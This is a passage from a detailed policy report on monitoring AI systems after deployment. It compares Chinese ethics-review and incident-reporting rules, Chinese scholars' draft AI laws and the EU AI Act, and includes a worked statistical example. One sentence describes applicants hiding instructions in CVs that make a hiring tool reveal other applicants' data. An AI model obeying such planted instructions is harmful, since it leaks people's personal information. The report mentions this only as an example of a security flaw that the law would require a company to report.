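Reports between reviews can also fail, because reviewers rely on the people reporting to give an accurate account. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The US government later alleged that toxic reactions in earlier participants should have ended the trial, and that researchers had misrepresented the clinical findings to regulators and review boards. The institutions settled in 2005 without admitting wrongdoing. If the allegations were right, the people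 with the duty to report had the information, but the boards could not act because they did not receive an accurate account.

In the United States, the Common Rule, which governs research on people funded by most federal departments, used to require continuing review at least once a year. The revised version, which most institutions had to follow from January 2019, drops this requirement for studies that qualify for a quicker form of review because they pose minimal risk, and for studies whose only remaining work is data analysis or collecting results from patients' ordinary care. A board can still require continuing review if it records its reasons. The departments behind the revision concluded that yearly review of such studies did little to protect participants and took up time that boards could spend on riskier research.

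The Chinese rules keep the duty to report changes, but their wording is weaker than the Common Rule's. Under the Common Rule, researchers must get a board's approval before they change an approved study, unless they need to remove an immediate danger to participants. The Chinese procedure for minor modifications implies that a team should submit them for review, but no article states plainly that the team must wait for approval before putting a change into use.

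The American reform supports a lighter procedure for low-risk AI, which China partly provides by letting two members do the review. It is weaker support for reviewing AI less often. A medical study's protocol usually stays much the same from year to year, and a study with only data analysis left can do little new harm, whereas a hiring tool can change every month while it ranks thousands of people.

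### Whether calendar reviews can keep pace

A team that releases a new version every three weeks will produce eight versions between two six-month reviews, and 17 in a year. A committee that meets every six months cannot catch a dangerous version before it has been in use for some time. Monthly reviews would shorten the delay, but they would multiply the work of committees that already vary widely in ability, and the American experience suggests that overworked reviewers end up checking paperwork.

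The duty to report changes works better than review at fixed intervals because it applies whenever the system changes. It also requires the project leader to look for changes in risk, so failing to notice one is a poor excuse. But it relies on the leader to report honestly when doing so may delay their own product. In the crane example, re-approval took long enough for a team on a three-week cycle to finish three more versions. A leader facing that delay has a strong incentive to describe a change as minor, and the missing definitions make this easy.

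Change reports also miss gradual shifts. Suppose each of eight updates to the hiring tool widens the gap between men's and women's pass rates by half a percentage point. The leader could reasonably consider each update too small to report, but together they would widen the gap by four points. The committee can catch this in a follow-up review if it compares the current version with the one it approved, rather than with the one from three weeks earlier.

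Committees could reduce both problems by agreeing, when they approve a project, on what the leader has to report. For the crane system, that could be any change to when an operator can intervene. For the hiring tool, it could be a one-point change in the gap since approval, or its first use to reject applicants without a human decision. The AI Measures do not require such a list, but a committee could ask for one in the monitoring plan that every applicant has to submit.

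Software may help reviewers handle frequent change reports. In July 2026, developers launched the second version of Yijian (一鉴), an AI system for ethics review that now covers AI projects, mainly in medicine, CCTV News reported. Such a tool could pick out the reports that need attention, but it would not help with changes that nobody reported.

The committee needs the system's version history for that. It already has to consider the team's logging before approval, and at each follow-up review it could compare every version in the logs with the reports it received. It would then learn of the crane team's new model by 1 December, and a project leader who expected the check would have more reason to report the change in September.

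## Incident reporting in Chinese law and in the drafts of an AI law

AI companies in China must tell their ethics committees about changes in risk, but no national law imposes a general duty to report AI failures to the state. Some failures fall under laws written for other problems, mainly the rules on cybersecurity incidents. Two groups of scholars have drafted AI laws that would go further, but neither draft has legal force.

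### The cybersecurity reporting rules in force

On 11 September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued national Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents. They took effect on 1 November and apply to network operators, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network in mainland China or provides services through one. Almost every company that offers AI online is a network operator.

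According to the CAC's published answers to journalists, an incident is an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and business applications in it, and that negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human error or a software defect, so an AI system that fails without being attacked can also cause an incident.

An operator that learns of an incident has to grade it. The lowest grade is "general". Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) sets out the thresholds for the other three, and passing any one of them is enough:

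| Effect of the incident | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan | Over 20 million yuan | Over 100 million yuan |
| Complete outage of critical information infrastructure | Over 10 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 6 hours |
| Outage of its main functions | Over 30 minutes | Over 3 hours | Over 24 hours |
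| People who lose essential services, such as water | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 10 million |

The reporting duty is better read as starting at "relatively major" incidents, because Article 4 attaches the deadlines to the top three grades. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) both read it this way, whereas Latham & Watkins says that operators must report even general incidents.

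Most companies have four hours to report to the CAC's office in their province. If the incident affects critical information infrastructure, such as the systems that run a power grid, the operator has one hour to tell the police and the authority that protects that sector's infrastructure. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own ministry's cyberspace office. A provincial CAC office must report a major incident to the national CAC within an hour.

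The reporting deadline appears to run from when the operator learns of the incident. In China Law Library's English translation of the Measures, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the duty to grade an incident begins "upon becoming aware" of it.

Because four hours leaves little time to investigate, the first report can be limited to the systems involved and the basic facts of what happened, its effects and the response. The operator supplies the suspected cause and other details later, "promptly" according to Latham & Watkins, but within 24 hours according to China Law Library's translation. Within 30 days of closing the incident, the operator must send a full report on the cause, the damage, who was responsible and what it has learned.

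### Which AI failures count

If thieves exploited a flaw in the hiring tool and copied the personal details of 1.2 million applicants, the tool company would have four hours to report it. If a biased update instead marked down 1.2 million applicants, the company would probably not have to report it, because no data would have leaked and nothing would have gone offline. The grading guidelines have a catch-all for other serious threats to social order or the public interest. A regulator could apply it to discrimination on that scale, but a company grading its own incident probably would not.

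The thresholds in the table do not cover physical injury either. If the port's crane software drives a load into a dock worker while the rest of the port keeps running, the accident meets none of the thresholds. Work-safety rules would require the port to report the injury, but to different officials, who may have no reason to examine the software.

The Measures fit AI agents better. An agent working on a company's computers might delete a customer database by mistake. That would be a software failure that damages data, and it would be reportable if the direct loss exceeded 5 million yuan (about US$700,000). Leaks can be reportable even when they affect few people, because a leak of "important data", the legal term in China for data that could endanger national security or the public if it got out, automatically raises an incident's grade (Mayer Brown, 2025). A model that repeated such data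 from its training set to a customer might therefore cause a reportable incident.

The rules also set a narrow threshold for harmful content. According to Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an incident is particularly major if illegal or harmful information spreads widely from the systems of provincial or higher government bodies, or from leading national news sites. One test is 100,000 reposts on social platforms, which a single harmful answer from a provincial government's chatbot could reach.

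An operator that pays another firm for security or maintenance still has the duty to report incidents, and its contract must require that firm to tell it about any incident the firm finds. The Measures do not clearly require such a clause in a contract with a company that only supplies the AI model, since that company provides neither service, but the operator would be wise to ask for one.

The Measures set no fines and rely on other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Before its recent amendment, that law had low penalties. The Beijing police's penalty guidelines list fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for ordinary operators that neglected their security duties. The amended law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious consequences. Operators face heavier penalties if late, missing or false reports lead to serious harm. They may escape punishment if they had reasonable protections,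 limited the damage and reported on time. This gives companies some reason to report incidents that the CAC might otherwise never discover.

### Data security, generative AI and the amended Cybersecurity Law

A company may also have to report a danger before it causes harm. Under the State Council's Network Data Security Regulations, in force since January 2025, a company that finds a security flaw in its product must fix it, tell users and report it. If the flaw threatens national security or the public interest, the company must report it within 24 hours. For example, if applicants could hide instructions in a CV that make a hiring tool reveal other people's applications, the company would have to act on that flaw even if nobody had used it. After a data security incident that harms people, the company must also notify those affected. It would have to tell applicants about such a leak of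 their CVs, but the Regulations would not require anyone to tell them about a biased ranking.

The rules on generative AI concentrate on content. King & Wood Mallesons, a Chinese law firm, describes the interim Measures of August 2023 as the country's first dedicated legislation on the technology. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A provider that finds a customer using the service for illegal activities must restrict or warn the customer, keep records and report. The Measures set no specific deadline for these reports, and they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. The duty to report illegal content would not apply if a chatbot's wrong medical advice injured somebody but was not itself illegal.

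Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, come closer to a general duty to monitor. Providers must regularly review and assess their models, data and results. The rules cover algorithms that rank information for users, so they may well apply to the hiring tool. But they set no interval for these reviews and impose no general duty to report problems that a provider finds.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new Article 20 calls for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, treats the article as a statement of principle that puts no direct duty on companies. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* also says the article sets no detailed obligations,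 but describes it as a legal basis for later AI rules. Older provisions of the same law still require companies to keep network logs for at least six months and to have an emergency plan.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that advises officials, recognises that these rules fit AI badly. It wrote in January 2026 that traditional management mechanisms are hard to adapt to AI, whose risks are more varied and harder to test for than those of ordinary networks and data.

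### What the 2024 scholars' draft would add

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the draft with the most detailed duties for AI systems in use. It is a proposal by six university academics and one employee of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

Article 41 would require developers and providers to keep logs, check regularly for vulnerabilities and monitor for attacks in real time. The checks cover open-source components, basic software and hardware, and the system's operating environment. The article does not mention checking the system's decisions, so a company could comply even if its hiring tool became steadily less fair. It leaves the retention period for logs to other rules. Countermeasures need only be proportionate to the risk and the cost, which would help small companies but would also give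 careless ones an excuse to do too little.

The risk assessment in Article 42 is broader. The company would have to consider possible discrimination, effects on the public and on individuals, and whether its protections work. It would also have to check whether the project had gone through technology-ethics review as the law requires, and record in the assessment if it had not. The company would have to keep the assessment for three years. Outside the critical category, it would not have to send the assessment to anyone, though inspectors could ask for it. Current practice may already be stricter on this point, since Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm with the regulator.

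Article 43 would require developers and providers to deal with any AI security incident immediately and report a major one "promptly". The draft does not define an incident. The translator notes that the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so a narrow reading would cover only attacks and breaches. But Article 42 puts discrimination first in its list for a 安全 risk assessment, which suggests that the drafters meant the word more broadly. On the broader reading, the biased hiring tool would have caused an incident, and the company would have to report it if it was major.

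Article 43 leaves the details to later regulations, which could take a long time to appear. The Cybersecurity Law has required operators to report incidents "in accordance with regulations" since June 2017, but the national Measures with the one-hour and four-hour deadlines took effect only more than eight years later. The draft also makes every ministry the overseer of AI in its own field, so the tool company might not know whether to report to the labour ministry, the CAC or MIIT.

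### Critical AI

The draft's stricter duties apply to critical AI. Article 50 lists three kinds: AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. Other laws could add to the list. The crane software would probably qualify because it can kill somebody. The hiring tool is a harder case because it would need to have a significant impact on dignity or a similar right.

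The authorities would identify critical AI and announce the results, and a provider would have seven working days after receiving notice to register. This would prevent a company from deciding for itself that its product is not critical, but a dangerous system might escape the stricter rules until an official noticed it. The draft gives no figures for foundation models. If a model must reach all three levels, a very powerful one that a company uses only internally might not qualify because it has few users.

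Once a system is in the category, its developer and provider must fix any problems that the yearly assessment finds and report to the authorities. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* describes a similar duty already in force for operators of critical information infrastructure, so the rule would extend an existing method to AI. Article 55 adds continuous monitoring and a duty to warn users, with no minimum level of risk for the warnings. Read literally, that duty would produce so many minor warnings that customers might miss a serious one.

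Under the draft, a company that knows of a significant risk and fails to act could have to pay punitive damages in serious cases. If it warned users and then did nothing, the warning would be good evidence that it knew. This gives companies a reason to fix problems quickly, but it might also discourage some from looking for them. The draft partly counters this by making a provider of critical AI liable for damage unless it can prove that it was not at fault, which would be difficult without monitoring records.

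Article 56 requires an emergency plan and a prompt report of any AI security incident, not only major ones. The company may shut the system down if necessary. The reporting duty would close the gap in current law for the injured dock worker, because the report would concern the crane software and would not depend on how long the port was out of operation.

Under Article 63, the authorities would collect and analyse safety information, publish warnings, grade incidents by their harm and reach, and hold regular emergency drills. If two ports reported the same crane fault, officials could warn other ports before they had an accident. The draft does not specify how ministries would combine their reports, although a national coordination mechanism would oversee their work.

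### Who would have to report

Most of the duties in the draft fall on developers and providers alike:

| Duty in the scholars' draft | Developer | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs and monitor for attacks (Article 41) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assess risks before release and after significant changes (42) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report major incidents (43) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report illegal use and illegal content (46, 47) | No | Yes | No |
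| Register critical AI (53) | No | Yes | No |
| Assess critical AI yearly and report (54) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclose risks of critical AI to users (55) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report all incidents with critical AI (56) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assess general-purpose AI regularly and report (77) | Yes | No | No |

Because the model company and the tool company have the same duty to report, each could assume that the other would do so after the model update that hurt mothers' rankings. The draft requires developers to help providers inform users about a product, but it has no similar rule for incident reports. A simple fix would be to require the provider to file the report and the developer to supply the technical details within a set time.

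The draft gives users few duties. They must follow general principles of safety and proper use, and users of critical AI must give priority to secure equipment. They can be liable for harm that is their fault. But an employer that noticed women disappearing from its shortlists would not have to tell the provider or the authorities, and neither would a port that noticed its cranes passing too close to people. This is the draft's most serious gap, because users are often the first to see the harm.

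Article 95 excludes scientific research and free, open-source AI. The open-source exclusion is large in China. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) cites research by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese open-source models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, ahead of American models at 15.8%. A company that sold a hiring tool built on one of these models would still be a provider, but the laboratory that released the model for free could be exempt from the reporting duties, even though it knew most about the model's faults.

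### The Model AI Law

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences leads the other main proposal. The title page of the first version, translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), shows that the research group began with a project on the state of AI ethics review in China. Version 3.0, which Zhou, Cao and colleagues published in June 2025 as *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, retains this focus and calls for ethics review throughout the AI life cycle.

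The scholars' draft treats ethics review mainly as an item to check in a risk assessment. The Model Law makes it part of continuing supervision, as the AI Measures do through follow-up review. A national law could also add fines, which the AI Measures lack.

The proposals also differ on control before release. Both put duties on developers and providers, but the Model Law gives the regulator more power at the start by requiring a licence for activities on a negative list. Other activities only need to be registered. Zhang and colleagues leave licensing to other laws and rely more on registration and yearly assessment once the state has identified a system as critical.

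The Model Law's protection for whistleblowers could matter more for reporting than either of these. The scholars' draft lets people complain to the authorities but does not protect employees who do so. Companies might conceal fewer incidents if they knew that their engineers could safely report them.

### Official legislation in late 2026

Caixin reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had no national AI law. The National People's Congress, the legislature, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but according to Legal 500 it has not published an official draft. At the local level, Shenzhen's AI regulation, in force since November 2022, provides for risk assessment and supervision that vary with the level of risk, according to AGORA's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022).

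On 31 July the spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency, said it would speed up work on an "AI Law" (人工智能法), Sina Finance reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the agency's technology department, promised safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life cycle of AI. He also said that developers and operators should manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative.

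Wang's statement creates no duty, and the report of it gives no deadline or recipient for the disclosures. A standard would bind companies only if the government made it mandatory or a law required them to follow it. If the word "operators" includes organisations that run AI in their own work, such as the port, an official law could cover the users whom the scholars' draft leaves out. Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under looser rules, so any new duties may take effect gradually.

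The government wants countries to share some of this information. Wang called for them to coordinate vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency responses, according to a Sina Finance bulletin. ifeng reports that China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China would have more to share through this channel if its companies had a clear duty to report incidents.

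According to an analysis from Fudan University, AI is developing so fast that hurried legislation may fail to keep pace and have limited effect. This is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into a statute, but a weaker one against a basic duty to report serious harm. The legislature could fix that duty in the law and let regulators update the list of incidents, as long as they wrote the list without repeating the earlier eight-year delay.

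## Monitoring high-risk systems in use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime, and gives deployers a smaller share of the work. No ethics committee takes part. Most of these duties will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

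### The provider's monitoring system

Article 72 requires providers to set up and document post-market monitoring, which tracks a system once it is in use. Providers must collect data "actively and systematically", so they cannot just wait for complaints. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. According to the Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

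The provider sets out its method in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. For the hiring tool, a good plan would name the figures the company compares each week, who looks at them and how large a gap between men and women would lead to an investigation. The Act prescribes none of these details and requires only that the monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Article 72 sets no interval for reviewing the data and does not require providers to send the results to a regulator, whereas Chinese ethics committees must report every year.

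Where relevant, the provider has to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For instance, many applicants now write their CVs with a chatbot. A hiring tool might score those CVs higher than equally good ones that people wrote themselves, which a test on older CVs would not reveal.

### What the logs record

Monitoring depends on records of what the system did. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The Act lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems,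 such as hiring tools, have to work out for themselves which events to log.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer, though data protection law can require a different period. Who controls the logs depends on where the software runs. The tool company probably holds them if the hiring tool is an online service, but it may have none if the tool runs on the employer's own servers.

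*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confused roles or poor oversight, which even complete logs can miss. In the hiring example, a log might show that a recruiter opened the ranking at 9:02 and rejected forty people at 9:03, but only if the provider had designed it to record the recruiter's actions. The paper is right that such records would be useful, but its legal argument is weaker because Article 12 does not specify most of what logs must contain.

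### From a finding to a correction

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life and includes evaluating new risks using data from post-market monitoring. If the tool company found that an update had lowered the scores of mothers with career gaps, it would have to add this risk to its analysis and decide what to do.

The article also ranks the remedies. The provider should first eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible, for example by retraining the model rather than only adding a warning to the manual. It should then add controls for any risk it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need.

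Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. China's AI Measures contain no recall duty.

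The Act sets no error rate at which the provider must act. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance, and the provider could reasonably use the same thresholds in monitoring. But the provider chooses them, so one that tolerates a five-point gap between men and women may take no action over a gap of four.

### What deployers have to do

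Article 26 gives deployers several duties that the Chinese scholars' draft does not give to users. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it operates. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A job applicant who knows that software ranked them is more likely to complain, which gives the employer another source of information about the system.

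The deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the quality of its monitoring depends heavily on what the provider writes. An instruction to "watch for bias" gives a recruiter little guidance. A better instruction would be to record the sex of everyone the tool rejects and send the totals to the provider each month.

If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor without undue delay. Serious incidents have separate reporting rules. Article 26 sets no conditions for resuming use, so a cautious deployer would wait until the provider had explained or fixed the problem.

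An employer that suspends a CV-screening tool loses some time, because its recruiters have to read every CV themselves. But if a hospital's scan-reading tool misses some tumours and catches others that doctors overlook, switching it off may harm more patients than leaving it on. Article 26 makes no exception for this. The hospital's best argument would be that the product-risk law the Act borrows covers only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose.

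### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on all the provider's duties without selling anything. Under Article 25, this happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

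A modification is substantial if it affects compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed, and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). A hospital that retrained a diagnostic tool on its own scans could therefore become its provider, unless the original provider had planned for local retraining. The definition leaves it unclear whether many ordinary updates are substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that AI systems change frequently and that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was preparing guidelines on the subject.

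The rule on changes of purpose is most likely to apply to small organisations. A firm with twelve employees that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a monitoring plan, a risk management system and technical documentation for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

In such cases, the original provider must normally supply adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give the new provider technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put that prohibition in its terms of use, and the twelve-person firm would then have the provider's duties without the original provider's help.

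The tool company in the hiring example is in a stronger position because it planned from the start to build a high-risk system. Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with the model company specifying the information and technical access it needs. The agreement could require notice before every model update, and that notice would have prompted the tool company to check its rankings in the week when mothers' scores fell.

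### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the rules, those for Annex III systems, were due to start. The reason given in its recitals is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and guidance, according to CERRE, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

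| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Template for the monitoring plan | Binding, due 2 February 2026 | Voluntary, due 2 September 2027 |

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans and a list of what every plan must contain. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a voluntary template, so that companies can adapt monitoring to their own organisation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that companies still need a monitoring system and a plan. But if the guidance arrives on its due date, companies that provide hiring tools will have only three months to use it.

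The loss of the binding list matters more than the delay, because a company can now write a vague plan without leaving out anything the law requires. EU guidance on medical devices offers a useful model. According to OpenRegulatory's summary, *MDCG 2025-10*, a manufacturer's plan should explain how it will detect a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents. The Commission could ask for the same in its AI template.

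The Omnibus also left it unclear when the monitoring duty in Article 72 starts, but the better reading is that providers do not have to monitor until the rest of the high-risk rules apply. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and contain the duties on risk management, logs and deployers. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, which Article 113 does not postpone, so read alone it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it requires providers to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, for a category of system that the postponed sections define. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the later dates for the high-risk rules and no earlier date for monitoring.

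Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling that system afterwards without complying with the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool that changes every few weeks will probably lose this exemption quickly, although its provider has a reason to describe each update as insignificant.

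The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. If the port with the automated cranes were in the EU, rules under the Machinery Regulation would govern the crane software. The Commission must write these rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the Act's articles on risk management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. The Omnibus does not list Article 26 among those articles. The crane manufacturer would therefore have to monitor the software, but unless the Commission adds a similar provision, the port would have no duty under the AI Act to suspend its use. Workplace safety law might still require the port to do so.

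### How many decisions it takes to notice a problem

A company can comply with every article of the EU AI Act and still fail to notice that its system has become worse, because small declines in performance are hard to distinguish from random variation.

Suppose the hiring tool makes a clear mistake, such as misreading a qualification, in 2% of its decisions, and an update raises this to 3%. To find out, somebody has to check decisions against the original CVs. The company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of checks it needs is approximately:

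n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ 0.01]² ≈ 1,400

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much chance affects the results at each error rate, and 0.01 is the rise the company wants to detect. In 1,400 decisions, the old version would make 28 mistakes on average and the new one 42. The company could investigate if it found 37 or more.

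This calculation assumes the company already knows the old error rate. If it has to estimate both the old and new rates, it needs about 3,000 checked decisions from each version. A company that tested every week at the 5% significance level would also get two or three false alarms a year from a tool that had not changed, so it would need a stricter threshold, which requires more data.

A simpler rule works for rare failures. If a system fails at a rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 300 uses without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

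Suppose each employer receives 1,200 applications a year and checks one decision in ten. The table shows what employers can learn alone and by pooling their results.

| Employers pooling their checks | Checked decisions a year | Time to reach 1,400 | Failure rate still possible after a year with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Almost 12 years | 1 in 40 |
| 20 | 2,400 | 7 months | 1 in 800 |
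| 200 | 24,000 | 3 weeks | 1 in 8,000 |

A single small employer therefore cannot detect a rise from 2% to 3% soon enough to be useful. It would also have deleted most of the evidence if it kept its logs for only six months. It can still notice a collapse in quality, or a single decision that makes no sense. It could also write fifty fictional CVs and run them through the tool after every update. A different ranking would give the employer a specific question to put to the provider, though it would not prove that the tool had become worse.

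Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose a diagnostic tool makes a fatal error once in 10,000 uses. A hospital that uses it 600 times a year would expect one such death about every 17 years, and would probably treat it as an isolated tragedy. If hospitals across Europe used the tool a million times a year, it would cause about 100 deaths annually. Nobody would see the pattern unless each hospital reported its single case, so a deployer should report a suspicious death at once instead of waiting for a trend.

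### Whether providers get the data they need

The provider is the natural party to pool results, but it can object that it does not see its customers' data, such as who got an interview. The Act only partly solves this problem. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant". Neither clearly obliges an employer that has noticed nothing wrong to send monthly figures.

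Privacy rules limit what an employer can share. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they may not transmit these data to other parties. An employer could check whether the tool ranks disabled applicants lower, but could not send the applicants' individual records to the tool company under this provision. The provision does not require deployers to make such checks.

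Employers could send totals instead, such as the numbers of men and women who applied, who passed the ranking and who got an interview. A provider can ask for these in its contract, and 200 small customers would together give it enough data to find many problems. Totals may still identify someone, for example when a vacancy had only one disabled applicant.

There is little evidence yet on how companies monitor high-risk systems under the Act, mainly because the duties have not started. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, draws on one practitioner's work with deployers of Annex III systems. The practitioner repeatedly found gaps in deployers' evidence of how they used, monitored and logged these systems, and describes a common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". One adviser's experience does not show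 how common the problem is.

American hospitals provide better numbers, although they are not subject to the Act. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a national survey from 2023. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had used data from their own health system to evaluate the models for accuracy, but only 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those that belonged to a larger health system were more likely to run these checks. A hospital that has evaluated a model may not keep monitoring it, so the share with continuous monitoring was probably lower.

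## Reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems in the EU

Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, which is December 2027 for uses such as hiring, according to the Latvian central bank's page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Providers therefore have no reports to learn from yet. Their main guide is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published with a draft reporting form on 26 September 2025.

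### The four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- (a) someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of duties in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

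For harm to health, the Commission draws on its guidance on medical devices. An injury is serious if it puts somebody in hospital, for example, and a psychological illness is serious if it keeps a person from significant everyday activities. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. The repair cost is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This threshold adds little, since a machine that no longer works has usually lost far more than 5% of its value. For harm to the environment, the draft refers to existing EU directives, under which seriousness depends on how large, lasting and reversible the damage is.

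The infrastructure category is narrow because the disruption must be irreversible. The Commission's examples include equipment that takes years to replace, contaminated water, and lost records that nobody can reconstruct. A faulty AI system could black out a country for two days without meeting this test, if the power came back and nothing was destroyed. The provider would still have to report any deaths under (a).

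Category (c) matters most for hiring. The Act omits the word "serious" from this category, but the Commission still reads it as limited to serious breaches. It says providers should report only breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The Commission's examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit score that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

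Some filter is sensible because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a literal reading of the Act would require providers to report every trivial privacy breach their systems caused. But the Commission's filter requires an interference to be both significant and large-scale, so a provider would probably not have to report that its face recognition system led the police to lock up one innocent person overnight. Requiring only one of the two conditions would cover that case and still exclude the trivial ones. The EU's Court of Justice could reject the "large scale" condition, because Article 3(49) does not contain it and guidance cannot change the Act.

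### Direct and indirect causes

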